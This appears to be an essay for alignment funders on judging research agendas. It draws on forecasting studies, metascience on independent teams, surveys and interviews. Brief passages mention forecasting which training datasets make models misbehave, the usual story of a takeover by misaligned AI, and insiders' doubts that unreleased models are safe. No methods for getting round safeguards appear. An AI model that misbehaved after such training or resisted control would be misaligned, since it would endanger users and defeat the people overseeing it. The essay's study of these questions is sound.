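In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of more recent forecasts and found the same error. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium problems in September 2026. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, experts did somewhat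 better, and the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. Todd had also been too cautious, predicting that models would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026; they reached 94% by September.

Many of these questions depended on whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would continue, and Todd gives this as a big reason for the misses. Anyone who assumed fast progress would have done well, whether their reasons were good or bad, so the results don't show that funders should take research advice from AI executives.

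The scorer's choices matter too. *AI 2027* is a scenario, published in 2025, in which AI advances extremely fast. Two of the people behind it, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, put actual progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. That figure came from grouping the predictions into categories. When they took the individual predictions instead, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. (With newer data, they have since raised their main estimate to about 75%.)

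No study seems to have tested whether people who forecast AI progress well are also good at judging research agendas. The nearest evidence is discouraging. In its forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between people's accuracy on short-run questions and their views on long-run risks. This evidence is weak, since 38 questions measure individual skill poorly and the analysis could easily have missed a modest link.

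Skill at forecasting AI progress may also carry over little to judging research agendas, because a forecaster can predict benchmark scores well by extending a line on a chart, a method that doesn't work for agendas. A good forecasting record is still relevant to the timing part of a funding decision. If an agenda needs ten years to produce anything useful, the funder should want to know what AI systems will be able to do by then.

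### Who can predict research results?

Some of the best evidence comes from replication projects. In 2012 and 2014, Anna Dreber and colleagues had researchers trade contracts that paid out if a psychology finding replicated, and treated the closing price as the group's estimate of the probability that it would. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled this work with three later projects, for a total of 103 findings from psychology, economics and other social science. The markets predicted 73% of the outcomes correctly. Averaging survey answers from the same people gave 66%, and the difference could be due to chance. Both methods overestimated how often findings would replicate, with average forecasts just above 60% when only 49% did.

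The markets predicted failures more reliably than successes. Of the 31 findings predicted to fail, three replicated, while about a third of those predicted to succeed failed. As with endorsements, doubts from people in the field seem more informative than confidence.

A simple rule would have predicted replication as well as the markets did. The p-value of a result is how often chance alone would produce something at least as strong. In the pooled data, 74% of findings with an original p-value of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28% of the rest. Someone who used only that threshold to predict replication would have been right between 72% and 74% of the time. Even without such a rule, laypeople seem to do better than chance, according to *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes*.

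New experiments are harder to predict because there is no original result to go on. In *Predicting Experimental Results: Who Knows What?* (2018), Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope asked 208 academics how hard people would work at a tedious typing task under 15 different incentives. The average forecast was more accurate than 96% of the individual ones. Citations, academic rank and experience with similar experiments did not predict who was accurate. The academics were better than non-experts at predicting how much work each incentive would produce, but no better at ranking them.

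AI researchers do not seem to be good at predicting which research ideas will work. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, recruited 25 of them to compare 45 pairs of ideas from published papers. For each pair, five researchers who knew the topic read summaries and predicted which idea had scored better on benchmarks. One of the five topics was alignment. The majority was right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance, and mathematically complex ideas that did not work often misled them. They spent only about nine minutes on each pair, so a careful reviewer might do better. Still, a funder should not put much weight on an expert's quick opinion that an idea will work.

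Experts may be much better at knowing which results they can predict than at predicting them. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested how well experts could predict the outcomes of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The experts also rated how predictable each outcome was. They were right only about 20% of the time overall, but their accuracy rose from about 5% on the outcomes they rated least predictable to about 80% on those they rated most predictable. A funder who asks for a prediction should also ask how predictable the expert thinks the outcome is.

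### Language models as forecasters

Wen and colleagues also trained a language model, GPT-4.1, on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs of ideas and gave it a tool for searching papers. The model got 64.4% of the experts' 45 pairs right, and 77% of a larger set of 1,585. On 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, which it could not have seen in training, it got 21 right. Random guessing would get at least 21 right about one time in 12.

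In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) reached 77.1% accuracy with a much smaller model after similar training, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without that training. However, they left out pairs of ideas with very close scores, which made the questions easier.

Chen and colleagues ran the forecasting test closest to alignment, which was to predict which datasets make models misbehave. When they asked leading models directly for a forecast, the results were close to chance. On a version of the test with equal numbers of each outcome, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got 48.8% right and Anthropic's Fable 5 got 51.0%. A system in which one model inspected the data and a simple statistical formula produced the forecast got 69.7%. Its Brier score (lower is better) was 0.134, compared with 0.17 for forecasting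 a 22% chance every time. When GPT-5.6 Sol received the same information as the formula, it ranked the cases almost as well, but its probabilities were so badly calibrated that it scored 0.206.

Models predict experimental results better when they can see how similar experiments turned out. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had models predict the numerical results of 1,173 AI experiments, given the earlier results from the same project. Random variation between runs limits how accurate any forecast can be, and the best models have closed about half the gap between that limit and the accuracy of simply repeating the last result. Even imperfect predictions can save money. In *AI Research Preference Models* (2026), researchers at Meta and two British universities used a language model to choose which experiments an AI agent should run. The agent then took about 15 hours to reach performance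 that had previously taken it 24.

Austin Chen's *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026) quotes one person who says that AIs are now superhuman at forecasting. The comment was about the chance of a crash in AI companies' valuations, and it may be true of such questions. For alignment experiments, a funder should treat a language model as one cheap forecaster among several until it has a track record of forecasting similar ones.

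### A team's own milestones

A team has a lot of control over whether it meets its own milestones, because it can set easy ones or release an unfinished tool on the promised day. A good record therefore shows that the team plans well and works reliably, which is useful to know, but its agenda could still be stagnant.

A milestone such as "Two papers by June" is a promise of output. "By June, our tool will find hidden flaws that the best existing tool misses" also predicts the result of an experiment, so the team could miss it however hard it worked. The funder should ask for a probability with each milestone. If a team gives 90% to all of them and meets half, it does not know where its difficulties lie. But a team has done nothing wrong if it misses an ambitious milestone to which it gave 40%, and a funder who punishes it will get only safe milestones next time, especially if payments depend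 on them.

### Predicting an experiment before anyone runs it

A funder can create a new forecasting record about the agenda itself instead of relying on old ones. *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?* mentions that advance forecasts help show how surprising a result is. This matters because nearly everybody feels afterward that they expected the result. Creating the record takes four steps.

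1. Pick an experiment that the team already plans to run and whose result the team and its critics disagree about. Write down what the team will measure, what counts as success and who decides. *An Experiment on Prediction Markets in Science* makes the same point about betting on experiments, which works only if everyone agrees beforehand how to judge the outcome.
2. Privately collect a probability from the team, from two or three informed critics, and from about five neutral forecasters, such as researchers in neighbouring fields. A language model and a simple rule can be added at almost no cost.
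3. Have the neutral forecasters predict twice, first from a bare description of the experiment and again after reading the team's explanation of what will happen and why. *Predictive Credit* (2026) uses a comparison of this kind to test explanations that AI research agents give.
4. Run the experiment and publish the forecasts with the result, whatever it is.

Suppose a team working on AI debate sees an 85% chance that its new rules will raise judges' accuracy on medical questions by at least ten percentage points, while critics see a 25% chance. If accuracy rises that much, the likelihood ratio is 85 to 25, or 3.4, and a funder who initially gave the two views equal odds should now put 77% on the team's. If it doesn't, the ratio is 15 to 75, and the funder should put 17% on the team's view.

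Now suppose the funder had picked an experiment to which the team gave 95% and the critics 90%. A success would have had a ratio of only 1.06, and it would take 23 such successes in a row to move the funder as far as the single contested one. A team that gets to choose the questions can build up an impressive record this way without ever risking anything. (One contested experiment can be so informative, when 196 questions barely separate two forecasters, because it tests a specific disagreement and not somebody's general skill.)

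The best outcome for an agenda is that its team correctly predicts a result that surprises everyone else, which is close to what Lakatos meant by predicting a new fact. If the team is repeatedly surprised by results that its critics expected, the critics probably understand the subject better. A result that surprises everyone may be a discovery or a mistake, so it is worth replicating. The funder can then see whether the team's next forecasts improve.

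A run of results that surprise nobody is harder to interpret. It implies that the experiments are settling few open questions, since even the critics knew what would happen, but it doesn't prove that the agenda is stagnant. Replications and safety checks are worth doing even when people expect them to succeed, and results may have become predictable because outsiders learned from the agenda's earlier work. If the neutral forecasters predict much better after reading the team's explanation, the agenda has produced knowledge that other people can use. If they did just as well from the bare description, the funder should ask the team to name an affordable experiment whose result informed people would disagree about. It is a bad sign if an experimental team can't think of one.

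Nobody seems to have tested this procedure as a guide to funding, and a team can cheat. It may have already run a small version of the experiment, so the funder should ask about pilots and share any results with all the forecasters. The team also usually runs the experiment itself, and can keep adjusting it until the prediction comes true. When a lot of money depends on the result, paying somebody else to run the experiment is safer.

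Theoretical agendas may have no experiments to predict. People can still forecast whether anyone will prove or refute a particular conjecture within a year, but such questions are few and slow to resolve, and the lack of a proof may mean only that the problem is hard.

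## Community traits that go with lasting results

A theoretical agenda may offer no experiment to predict, but a layperson can still observe who writes the papers, who funds the work, whether outsiders join, and whether researchers check each other's work. Metascience has linked several such community traits to lasting results. The evidence is uneven, with some from a natural experiment, some from correlations, and some from computer simulations. Most of the data come from biomedicine.

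### Independent teams

The largest study of independence, *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2019), examined 51,292 claims from 3,363 papers. Each claim was that a particular drug or chemical increases or decreases the activity of a particular gene. The study compared these claims with results from a US programme in which robots had run the same kind of experiment on a huge scale, regardless of what anyone had published. A claim counted as replicated if the robots' result went in the same direction, which would happen about half the time by chance.

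The main results cover the 41% of interactions that were consistent across different cells, doses and times. Claims with little support, nearly all from a single paper, replicated 60% of the time, which is 19% more often than chance. Claims with very high support, from about seven papers on average, replicated 45.5% more often than chance (the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 22% to 74%). Claims were therefore generally more likely to replicate when several papers agreed on them.

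Danchev and colleagues then asked whether it matters who agrees, using 2,493 claims supported by more than one paper. For each pair of papers on a claim, they divided the number of shared authors by the number of distinct authors across both papers. Independence is 1 minus the average of these overlaps. Suppose A, B, C and D write one paper, A, B and E write another, and F and G write a third. The first two papers share two of five authors, an overlap of 0.4, and the other pairs share none. The average is 0.13, so independence is 0.87. If A and B had written the third paper instead, independence would be 0.48.

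They measured centralisation by applying the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, to the number of papers per author. The coefficient is high when a few people appear on most of the papers about a claim.

Claims with the most independent authors in the data had 6.3 times the odds of replicating as claims with the least independent authors. Claims from the most centralised community had 0.36 times the odds of claims from the least centralised, which would cut a 60% chance of replication to 35%. Among widely supported claims, those from decentralised communities were about 45% more likely to replicate than those from centralised ones. Widely supported claims from centralised communities were only about as likely to replicate as claims from a single paper. When they come from one circle, seven papers may therefore be little better evidence than one, and the same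 may be true of five endorsements.

A likely reason is that people who work together rarely contradict each other in print. Two papers on the same claim disagreed in 28 of 2,514 cases (about 1%) when they shared an author, and 11% of the time when they didn't.

This evidence is only correlational, as Danchev accepted. *Will decentralised collaboration increase the robustness of scientific findings in biomedical research?*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, suggests that outside labs may choose to work on results that already look reliable, in which case reliability would lead to independent work rather than result from it. Evans replied that outside labs could hardly know in advance which claims were right, and that labs probably avoid publishing results that contradict their own. A correlation is enough for a funder who wants a signal of reliability, but it is weaker support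 for breaking up a productive lab in the hope of making its results more reliable.

### Room for newcomers

There is better causal evidence about what happens to a subfield when a dominant figure dies. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They compared these scientists' subfields with similar ones whose leading scientists were still alive. The timing of a death has little to do with the state of a subfield, so any later difference between the two groups is probably an effect of the death.

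After a star scientist died, their former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, and everybody else published 8.6% more. Within five years the increase had made up for the loss. The growth was greatest among the most influential papers. The number in the top 1% by citations rose by about 38%, while the number of rarely cited papers did not grow. Most of the extra work came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its main questions but used newer ideas from elsewhere.

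The stars do not seem to have deliberately kept outsiders away. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on panels that award NIH grants, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders preferred not to challenge a famous scientist in that scientist's own subfield. Among subfields that lost the most eminent stars, outsiders' output grew by about 14% where co-authorship was loose and 7% where it was cliquish. That comparison is correlational, and the difference is not statistically significant.

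The benefit to science as a whole is unclear, because the newcomers wrote less in their old fields and so their total output did not rise. Azoulay and colleagues also warn that gatekeeping may help a field early on, when people need shared assumptions and methods to build on each other's work.

*Don't follow the leader* (Kelty, Baten and colleagues, 2023) reports a related pattern in citation data. Scientists with strong ties to superstars published more and were cited more, but their work was less innovative and more redundant. This is also a correlation, and superstars may attract a particular kind of collaborator.

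A funder can check for newcomers by counting how many of the past two years' papers on an agenda come from people who are new to it and have never co-authored a paper with its founders. If the agenda still has no such papers after several years, the funder should ask researchers in neighbouring fields why they haven't worked on it.

### More than one approach

Philosophers have used computer models to study how a community can settle on the wrong answer too soon. Kevin Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) gives an example with four medical researchers. They know how well an old treatment works and must decide whether to try a new one. Their estimates of the chance that the new one is better are 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each uses the treatment they think is better, so only the last two test the new one.

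The new treatment is better, but both tests go slightly badly by chance. Each result was 40% likely if the new treatment is better and 60% likely if it is worse. When all four researchers hear about both tests, their estimates of the chance that the new treatment is better drop to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. Everyone now prefers the old treatment, so nobody tests the new one again or discovers the mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only one result, their estimate would have been 56%, and the testing would have continued.

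In Zollman's simulations of small groups, researchers who saw only two neighbours' results settled on the better treatment more often than those who saw everyone's, but took much longer.

The advantage of limited communication turned out to be fragile. Zollman had assumed that the two treatments worked 50% and 50.1% of the time. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the simulations with a wider range of numbers. With ten researchers, the advantage fell below two percentage points when the better treatment worked 51% of the time, and it vanished at 52.5%. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, groups that shared everything were right 99.1% of the time and needed about 20 rounds, while groups with limited communication were always right but needed 1,977. *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific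 Interaction* changed other assumptions and concluded that the effect of communication depends heavily on context.

Limited communication helped only when there were few researchers, little data and nearly equal options. Alignment seems to fit that description, but Rosenstock and colleagues caution that nobody knows which real communities resemble which models. They also point out that it works better to have some researchers keep working on the less popular option and to demand more data before dropping an option.

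A more robust finding, which held in all the models discussed in *How should we promote transient diversity in science?*, is that communities need a variety of beliefs for a while. The paper also notes that the mechanisms that preserve variety can delay agreement on a good theory. A funder can ask whether anyone is trying a second approach to the agenda's main problem, and what evidence would make people give up either approach. Asking this is more useful than discouraging researchers from talking to each other, which a funder has no reason to do.

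### Shared instruments and agreement

Variety has to end at some point if a field is to settle questions. In *Why the Social Sciences Won't Become High-Consensus, Rapid-Discovery Science* (1994), the sociologist Randall Collins argued that natural scientists agree on older results and move on because of their equipment, while social scientists keep returning to the same disputes. Natural scientists modify an instrument, discover something new with it, and use what they learn to modify it again. A new discovery brings more credit than an old argument, so they leave the argument behind. Collins relied on historical comparison, so there is no effect size to report.

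Interpretability has something like this, since researchers can borrow each other's tools and try them on publicly available models. Agent foundations has no comparable equipment. If Collins is right, its researchers will be slow to agree even if the agenda is healthy, so a funder should not count that heavily against it.

If a shared tool is faulty, every team that uses it may get the same wrong answer. In the drug-gene study, the odds of replication were 6.3 times as high with the most varied methods as with the least varied, and author independence made an equally large difference. Ideally, researchers would use a shared tool to make discoveries quickly and a different one to check the important ones.

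Citation patterns can show whether scientists are reaching agreement. In *The Temporal Structure of Scientific Consensus Formation* (2010), Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman examined disputes such as whether smoking or coffee causes cancer. While scientists disagree, the papers on a question tend to form clusters that mostly cite their own members. Shwed and Bearman measured the strength of these divisions, called modularity, and found that the divisions became less important as consensus formed. In some disputes, scientists answered a question and moved on to a harder one, while in others they kept returning to similar questions without settling them, which is closer to stagnation.

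Their evidence is a set of descriptive case studies, and the method needs far more papers than most alignment agendas have. It also detects agreement, and a community can agree on something false. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) argues that as scientists come to share methods, data and collaborators, they feel more certain while their findings become less likely to replicate. *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework* shows mathematically that repeated confirmation does not guarantee a community will reach the truth. Agreement is most convincing when it follows a test by people who had expected the opposite result.

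### What the community rewards

Bad research habits can spread even if nobody cheats or chooses them. In *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016), Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath simulated a population of labs that differ in how much effort they put into rigour. In their model, less careful labs publish more papers, and more of their findings are false. The labs that publish most are the most likely to produce new labs, which inherit their methods. Over time, effort falls and false findings increase. Replicating studies and penalising labs whose results fail to replicate slows this decline but does not stop it.

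A model can only show that this could happen. But Smaldino and McElreath also reviewed about 60 years of evidence on statistical power, the chance that a study will detect a real effect. In the social and behavioural sciences, the average power to detect a small effect was about 24% and had not improved despite decades of complaints from statisticians.

Funders themselves influence these rewards. If they renew grants based on paper counts, they create roughly the conditions in the model. A funder can ask a team whom it last hired or promoted, and for what work. It can also ask whether anyone working on the agenda has ever won a grant after publishing a null result.

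### Maps of the AI safety field

Several groups have mapped who works with whom in AI safety, but none has tested whether the structure of these networks predicts reliable results. *What holds AI safety together?*, a study by social science PhD students, maps the co-authors of 200 papers from 2015 to 2025. More than 95% of the 1,815 authors belonged to one connected network. Fewer than 10% had more than one affiliation, but they made up over 60% of the top quarter of authors ranked by how much they linked others. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced the most papers but were more insular than universities and non-profits.

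The students chose the papers by hand to represent what practitioners see as the canon. Commenters objected that 200 papers were too few and that the sample probably missed much of the work from fellowship programmes. The network is also weak evidence about independence in Danchev's sense, because two people connected through a long chain of co-authors can still check each other's claims independently.

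*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) used an AI model to classify every paper accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019, and found 2,328 on AI safety. The yearly count rose from 9 in 2019 to 999 in 2026, with one of that year's three conferences still to come. Five of the nine papers from 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 (16%) of the 954 papers from 2026 that could be checked. These are minimum figures, since the search missed some links.

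Most of the field's growth at these conferences has therefore come from outside its established institutions. What happened after the deaths of star scientists suggests that this is encouraging. But some newcomers may be relabelling capability research, and the study did not measure how much each paper matters for serious risks.

Funding is much more concentrated. Open Philanthropy was credited in 120 papers, compared with 10 for the Long-Term Future Fund, the next philanthropic funder.

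A third study looked at the division between AI safety, which concentrates on controlling advanced systems, and AI ethics, which concentrates on present harms such as bias. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers from 12 conferences. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, and 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two. A funder could therefore look for reviewers in AI ethics. People who study transparency there know many interpretability methods but are less likely to have worked with the people they would be reviewing. Some will think safety research distracts from present harms, so it is better to ask them about a specific result than about the whole agenda.

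### How far the findings carry over

These biomedical findings are hard to apply to alignment. Danchev and colleagues studied thousands of claims with yes-or-no answers, while an alignment agenda may rest on half a dozen claims that are difficult to state precisely. A two-year-old agenda may also have only one team because nobody else has had time to join. Even in the drug-gene literature, 89% of claims had support from only one paper, so an untested claim is normal and not by itself a sign of trouble.

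The most serious difference is access. Some alignment experiments need large amounts of computing power or a company's unreleased models, so outsiders cannot repeat them. Azoulay and colleagues say that the rules of access will probably favour insiders where research needs scarce, expensive equipment, and they leave open whether their findings apply to industrial research. They looked separately at subfields that rely on clinical trials, which also need a lot of infrastructure. The effects were similar in size, but there were too few of these subfields for a firm conclusion.

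Independent checks are possible even when researchers share expensive equipment. Particle physicists share one collider at CERN, but two separate teams, ATLAS and CMS, built their own detectors there, and both found the Higgs boson in 2012. An AI company could similarly let an outside team test a claim on its internal models. Teams in other countries could also check results. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI safety research*, 20% of the most-cited AI safety articles had Chinese authors and 58% had American authors. Many of the Chinese authors probably have different funders and employers from the American teams.

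Independence is the trait most likely to matter in alignment too, because people in every field are reluctant to contradict their co-authors and themselves. The evidence on newcomers shows cause and effect more convincingly, but it measures publications and citations, which are only indirect signs of reliability. The network models are most useful for suggesting questions.

### A one-day assessment

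A funder can turn this into four counts that a non-specialist could make in about a day, using an AI model to extract names and acknowledgements. The first step is to list all the papers and substantial forum posts on the agenda, including those by critics and by people with no connection to the founders, and draw 20 at random.

1. Find the five most frequent authors in the full list, and count how many of the 20 papers include at least one of them.
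2. Sort the 20 papers into teams, treating papers with the same senior author (usually the last one named) as the work of one team. Note each team's employer and funders, and count how many teams share the most common one.
3. Write down the agenda's central claims, meaning the ones that later work depends on. For each, check whether a team with no authors in common has tested it. A citation or a favourable mention does not count as a test.
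4. Search for any claim that its authors have publicly withdrawn or narrowed.

Here are two invented agendas, both about six years old.

| | Agenda A | Agenda B |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with one of the five most frequent authors | 17 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Teams that share a funder or employer | 5 of 5 | 7 of 11 |
| Central claims that another team has tested | 1 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Tested claims that held up | 1 of 1 | 3 of 4 |
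| Claims that their authors have withdrawn | 0 | 1 |

Agenda A has a perfect record only because outsiders have tested almost none of its claims. Its 20 papers could all depend on the same mistake. In agenda B, one claim failed and its authors withdrew it. Healthy agendas settle questions this way, even though a withdrawal looks worse in a progress report.

The count of tested claims deserves the most weight. Suppose other teams have tested at least half of the central claims in 60% of healthy agendas and 20% of stagnant ones. These rates are guesses, since nobody has measured them for alignment. Agenda B meets that threshold, which is three times as likely for a healthy agenda as for a stagnant one, so a funder who started with a 40% estimate that it was healthy should go up to 67%. Agenda A misses the threshold, which is half as likely for a healthy agenda as for a stagnant one (40% against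 80%), so a funder who started at the same 40% should go down to 25%.

It would be wrong to multiply in a further ratio for each of the other counts, because an agenda with more teams will tend to have more outside tests. Danchev and colleagues found the same overlap. When they put all their measures into one model, centralisation and the amount of support accounted for most of what the others had seemed to explain. The first two counts are more useful for checking whether the outside tests were independent. A funder should give a test less credit if the team that ran it has the same employer as the team that made the claim.

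A shared funder is weaker evidence than a shared employer. Open Philanthropy supported so much of the field that researchers on both healthy and stagnant agendas will often share it as a funder. A lack of withdrawn claims is also weak evidence, because researchers rarely contradict their earlier work. When they do, as Google DeepMind's interpretability team did over sparse autoencoders, a funder learns that they will report bad news about their own agenda.

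Twenty papers is a small sample. If 10 of them include one of the top five authors, the share for the whole agenda could be from about 30% to 70%, so only large differences mean much. A tiny agenda will also look centralised whatever its quality, because it has few authors.

For an agenda less than about three years old, the counts are more useful as a baseline than as a verdict, and the funder can repeat them two years later with newly published papers. If the five most frequent authors now appear on 10 of 20 papers, down from 17, and two more central claims have survived outside tests, the agenda no longer depends on its founders. If nothing has changed, the funder should find out whether other teams wanted to test the claims but could not get access, or did not think the claims were worth testing.

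## Why insiders hold back, and what surveys and interviews recover

Insiders are people who work on an agenda, or close enough to it to judge it technically. If no other team has tested the agenda's main claims, insiders often know why. They also know which experiments failed, which projects a team quietly dropped and which colleagues have lost faith in the work. Little of this is published. *Big Picture AI Safety*, an interview study from the research non-profit FAR AI, observes that many opinions in the field exist only in people's heads and in "lunchtime conversations" at AI companies and shared offices.

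Leaving out failed experiments can make an ineffective method look effective. Suppose a method does nothing but appears to work by chance in one test out of ten. A team that tries it on 12 models has a 72% chance of getting at least one success to write up. A funder would read only about the success, but the team's colleagues may also have heard about the failures.

Insiders can sometimes see early on that an agenda will fail. In 2026 the interpretability researcher Dan Braun posted a tribute to people who had taken risks on ambitious alignment work that did not succeed. Braun remarked that it may have been obvious to many others at the time that much of this work would lead nowhere. Braun had planned to include a list of examples, which a funder would have wanted to see, but considerately left it out because choosing whose work to include without a more thorough analysis felt uncomfortable.

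### What keeps them quiet

Braun's post also complained that "job and funding incentives are biased against research ambition". In later comments, Braun guessed that one independent researcher could earn at least ten times as much by doing less ambitious safety work at an AI company. Funders also struggle to evaluate ambitious proposals, which seldom have good short-term milestones. Braun did not mean this mainly as a criticism of grantmakers, and thought Coefficient was trying to overcome the problem. Braun was writing about which problems researchers choose, but the same incentives affect what they say. A researcher who took a well-paid job on an unambitious agenda has little reason to tell a funder that it lacks ambition.

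Criticism is also risky because there are so few funders. A researcher who tells a Coefficient grantmaker that an agenda has stalled may be criticizing the work of someone who will review the researcher's next proposal. Employees at the companies often own shares. Many at Anthropic cannot sell most of theirs yet, so a researcher who publicly doubted the company's safety work could lower the value of their own shares.

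Employees may also fear for their jobs. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, over allegations that they had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The three had been involved in investigating the Hugging Face hack, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). They denied mishandling sensitive information and wrote in an open letter that communications about the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak", as quoted in *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). OpenAI replied that they had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. Whichever account is right, OpenAI's researchers now have a reason to be careful about what they tell funders.

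Friendship also makes people careful. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes the disclosure and argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Some insiders may also worry that a donor who hears one agenda has failed will stop funding alignment altogether instead of funding a better agenda. People rarely admit to this motive, so it is hard to say how common it is.

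Other insiders have no doubts to hide because they have convinced themselves that their work matters. *What just happened?*, an essay on the field's history, argues that researchers can easily rationalise their work as important, because they can imagine so many futures and focus on those in which it helps. The essay describes this problem as especially bad inside AI companies. Anonymity won't help with self-deception, but questions about specific results may.

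### The AE Studio survey

In spring 2024 AE Studio, a company with its own alignment agenda, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, describe the results. They recruited almost everyone through a post on LessWrong, a discussion site popular in AI safety, and offered to donate $40 to an AI safety organisation for each eligible respondent. Respondents rated statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Each statement came first in the form "I think X" and later in the form "I think the community believes X". The second answer is a predicted opinion, a respondent's estimate of how colleagues will answer the same question. (Survey designers can also use predicted opinions to reward candour.)

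Most respondents did not think alignment research was on track to solve the problem before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, or that existing agendas covered the plausible approaches well. They knew their colleagues' views on some subjects much better than on others.

| Subject | Respondents' own views | What they predicted colleagues would think |
|---|---|---|
| Most promising agendas | Evaluations and interpretability first, theoretical work last | Much the same ranking |
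| AGI within five years | Most did not expect it | Most would expect it |
| Whether safety and capability work conflict | Mostly no | Mostly yes |
| Importance of high intelligence in a researcher | Moderate | About 2.5 times as high |

This is probably because everyone can see from papers, jobs and grants which agendas are popular, but people get their impression of what colleagues believe about timelines from whoever talks about timelines most. An insider can therefore be wrong about what "the field" thinks, so a funder should ask for the insider's own opinion. Such mistakes may also keep people quiet, because a researcher who wrongly believes that colleagues disagree is less likely to speak up.

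Respondents selected themselves, and only about 40% had been in the field for two years or more. The donations came to roughly $3,720, enough for 93 people at $40 each, so some of the 125 respondents may not have met the criteria. Berg and colleagues kept all 125 in most analyses and report that stricter criteria did not change the key results.

AE Studio also had an interest in the outcome, because it favours neglected approaches and took the respondents' pessimism as a reason to pursue them. Berg and colleagues are open about this preference, and they released the anonymised data and code for others to check. Respondents who depend on grants also had some reason to say that the problem is unsolved and needs more work.

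Even at face value, the pessimism was about the field as a whole. A researcher could think that alignment was off track but that their own agenda was healthy, and the survey had no question about which agendas had stopped making progress. Its ranking shows what was popular in 2024.

### What newer surveys add

In February 2026, 59 people invited to a summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety let their survey answers be published. They could pick up to three of 14 sub-fields as most needing significantly more resources, and only 15% picked technical AI safety research, which came tenth. Advocacy and policy did much better. Leaders may have lost faith in technical research, or they may only have thought it already had more money than the alternatives. One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly for their views and had recommended memos promoting some of the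 priorities the survey then found. An organiser replied that many people had probably answered before reading the memos. A funder reading such a result should find out who was invited and what they had read before answering.

A company's survey of its own staff has other problems. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic published in February and concluded that the report's survey of how staff used AI models provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size, its framing and how finely its questions distinguished between answers. METR's earlier research had also shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Insiders are probably more reliable about things they have seen, such as whether an experiment worked, than about quantities they have to estimate.

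### Interviews and people who leave

An interviewer can ask what someone meant, which a questionnaire cannot do. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, the interviewer spoke to 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024, using a standard list of questions, and asked them to answer from their own understanding instead of deferring to others. The field turned out to be more divided than an outsider might infer. Seven people accepted the usual story of a takeover by misaligned AI to some degree, and two explicitly rejected it. (These are minimum counts, because not every interview covered every topic.)

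When asked what mistakes the field had made, interviewees mentioned relying too much on theoretical arguments, being too insular and not thinking independently enough. There was no consensus, and the study includes a warning to take its findings lightly. The sample was small and not representative, and the interviewer had to interpret the answers. Still, the interviews would give a funder criticisms that rarely appear in grant reports.

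People who have left can often speak more freely, but their reasons for leaving may not be the obvious ones. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked at FAR AI and Redwood Research, quit an AI safety job in December 2025 because there was "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* explains that Garriga-Alonso thinks current methods will be enough. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, disagrees and told the newsletter that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models are not yet really superhuman. A funder who only counted departures would have wrongly concluded that Garriga-Alonso had given up on the research. This departure is evidence about whether speculative work is still needed, but it doesn't show much about whether any particular agenda is healthy.

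### Private doubts at Anthropic and OpenAI

In November 2026 Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest unreleased models could be safely released (Mills 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). The report relied on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and pointed out that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

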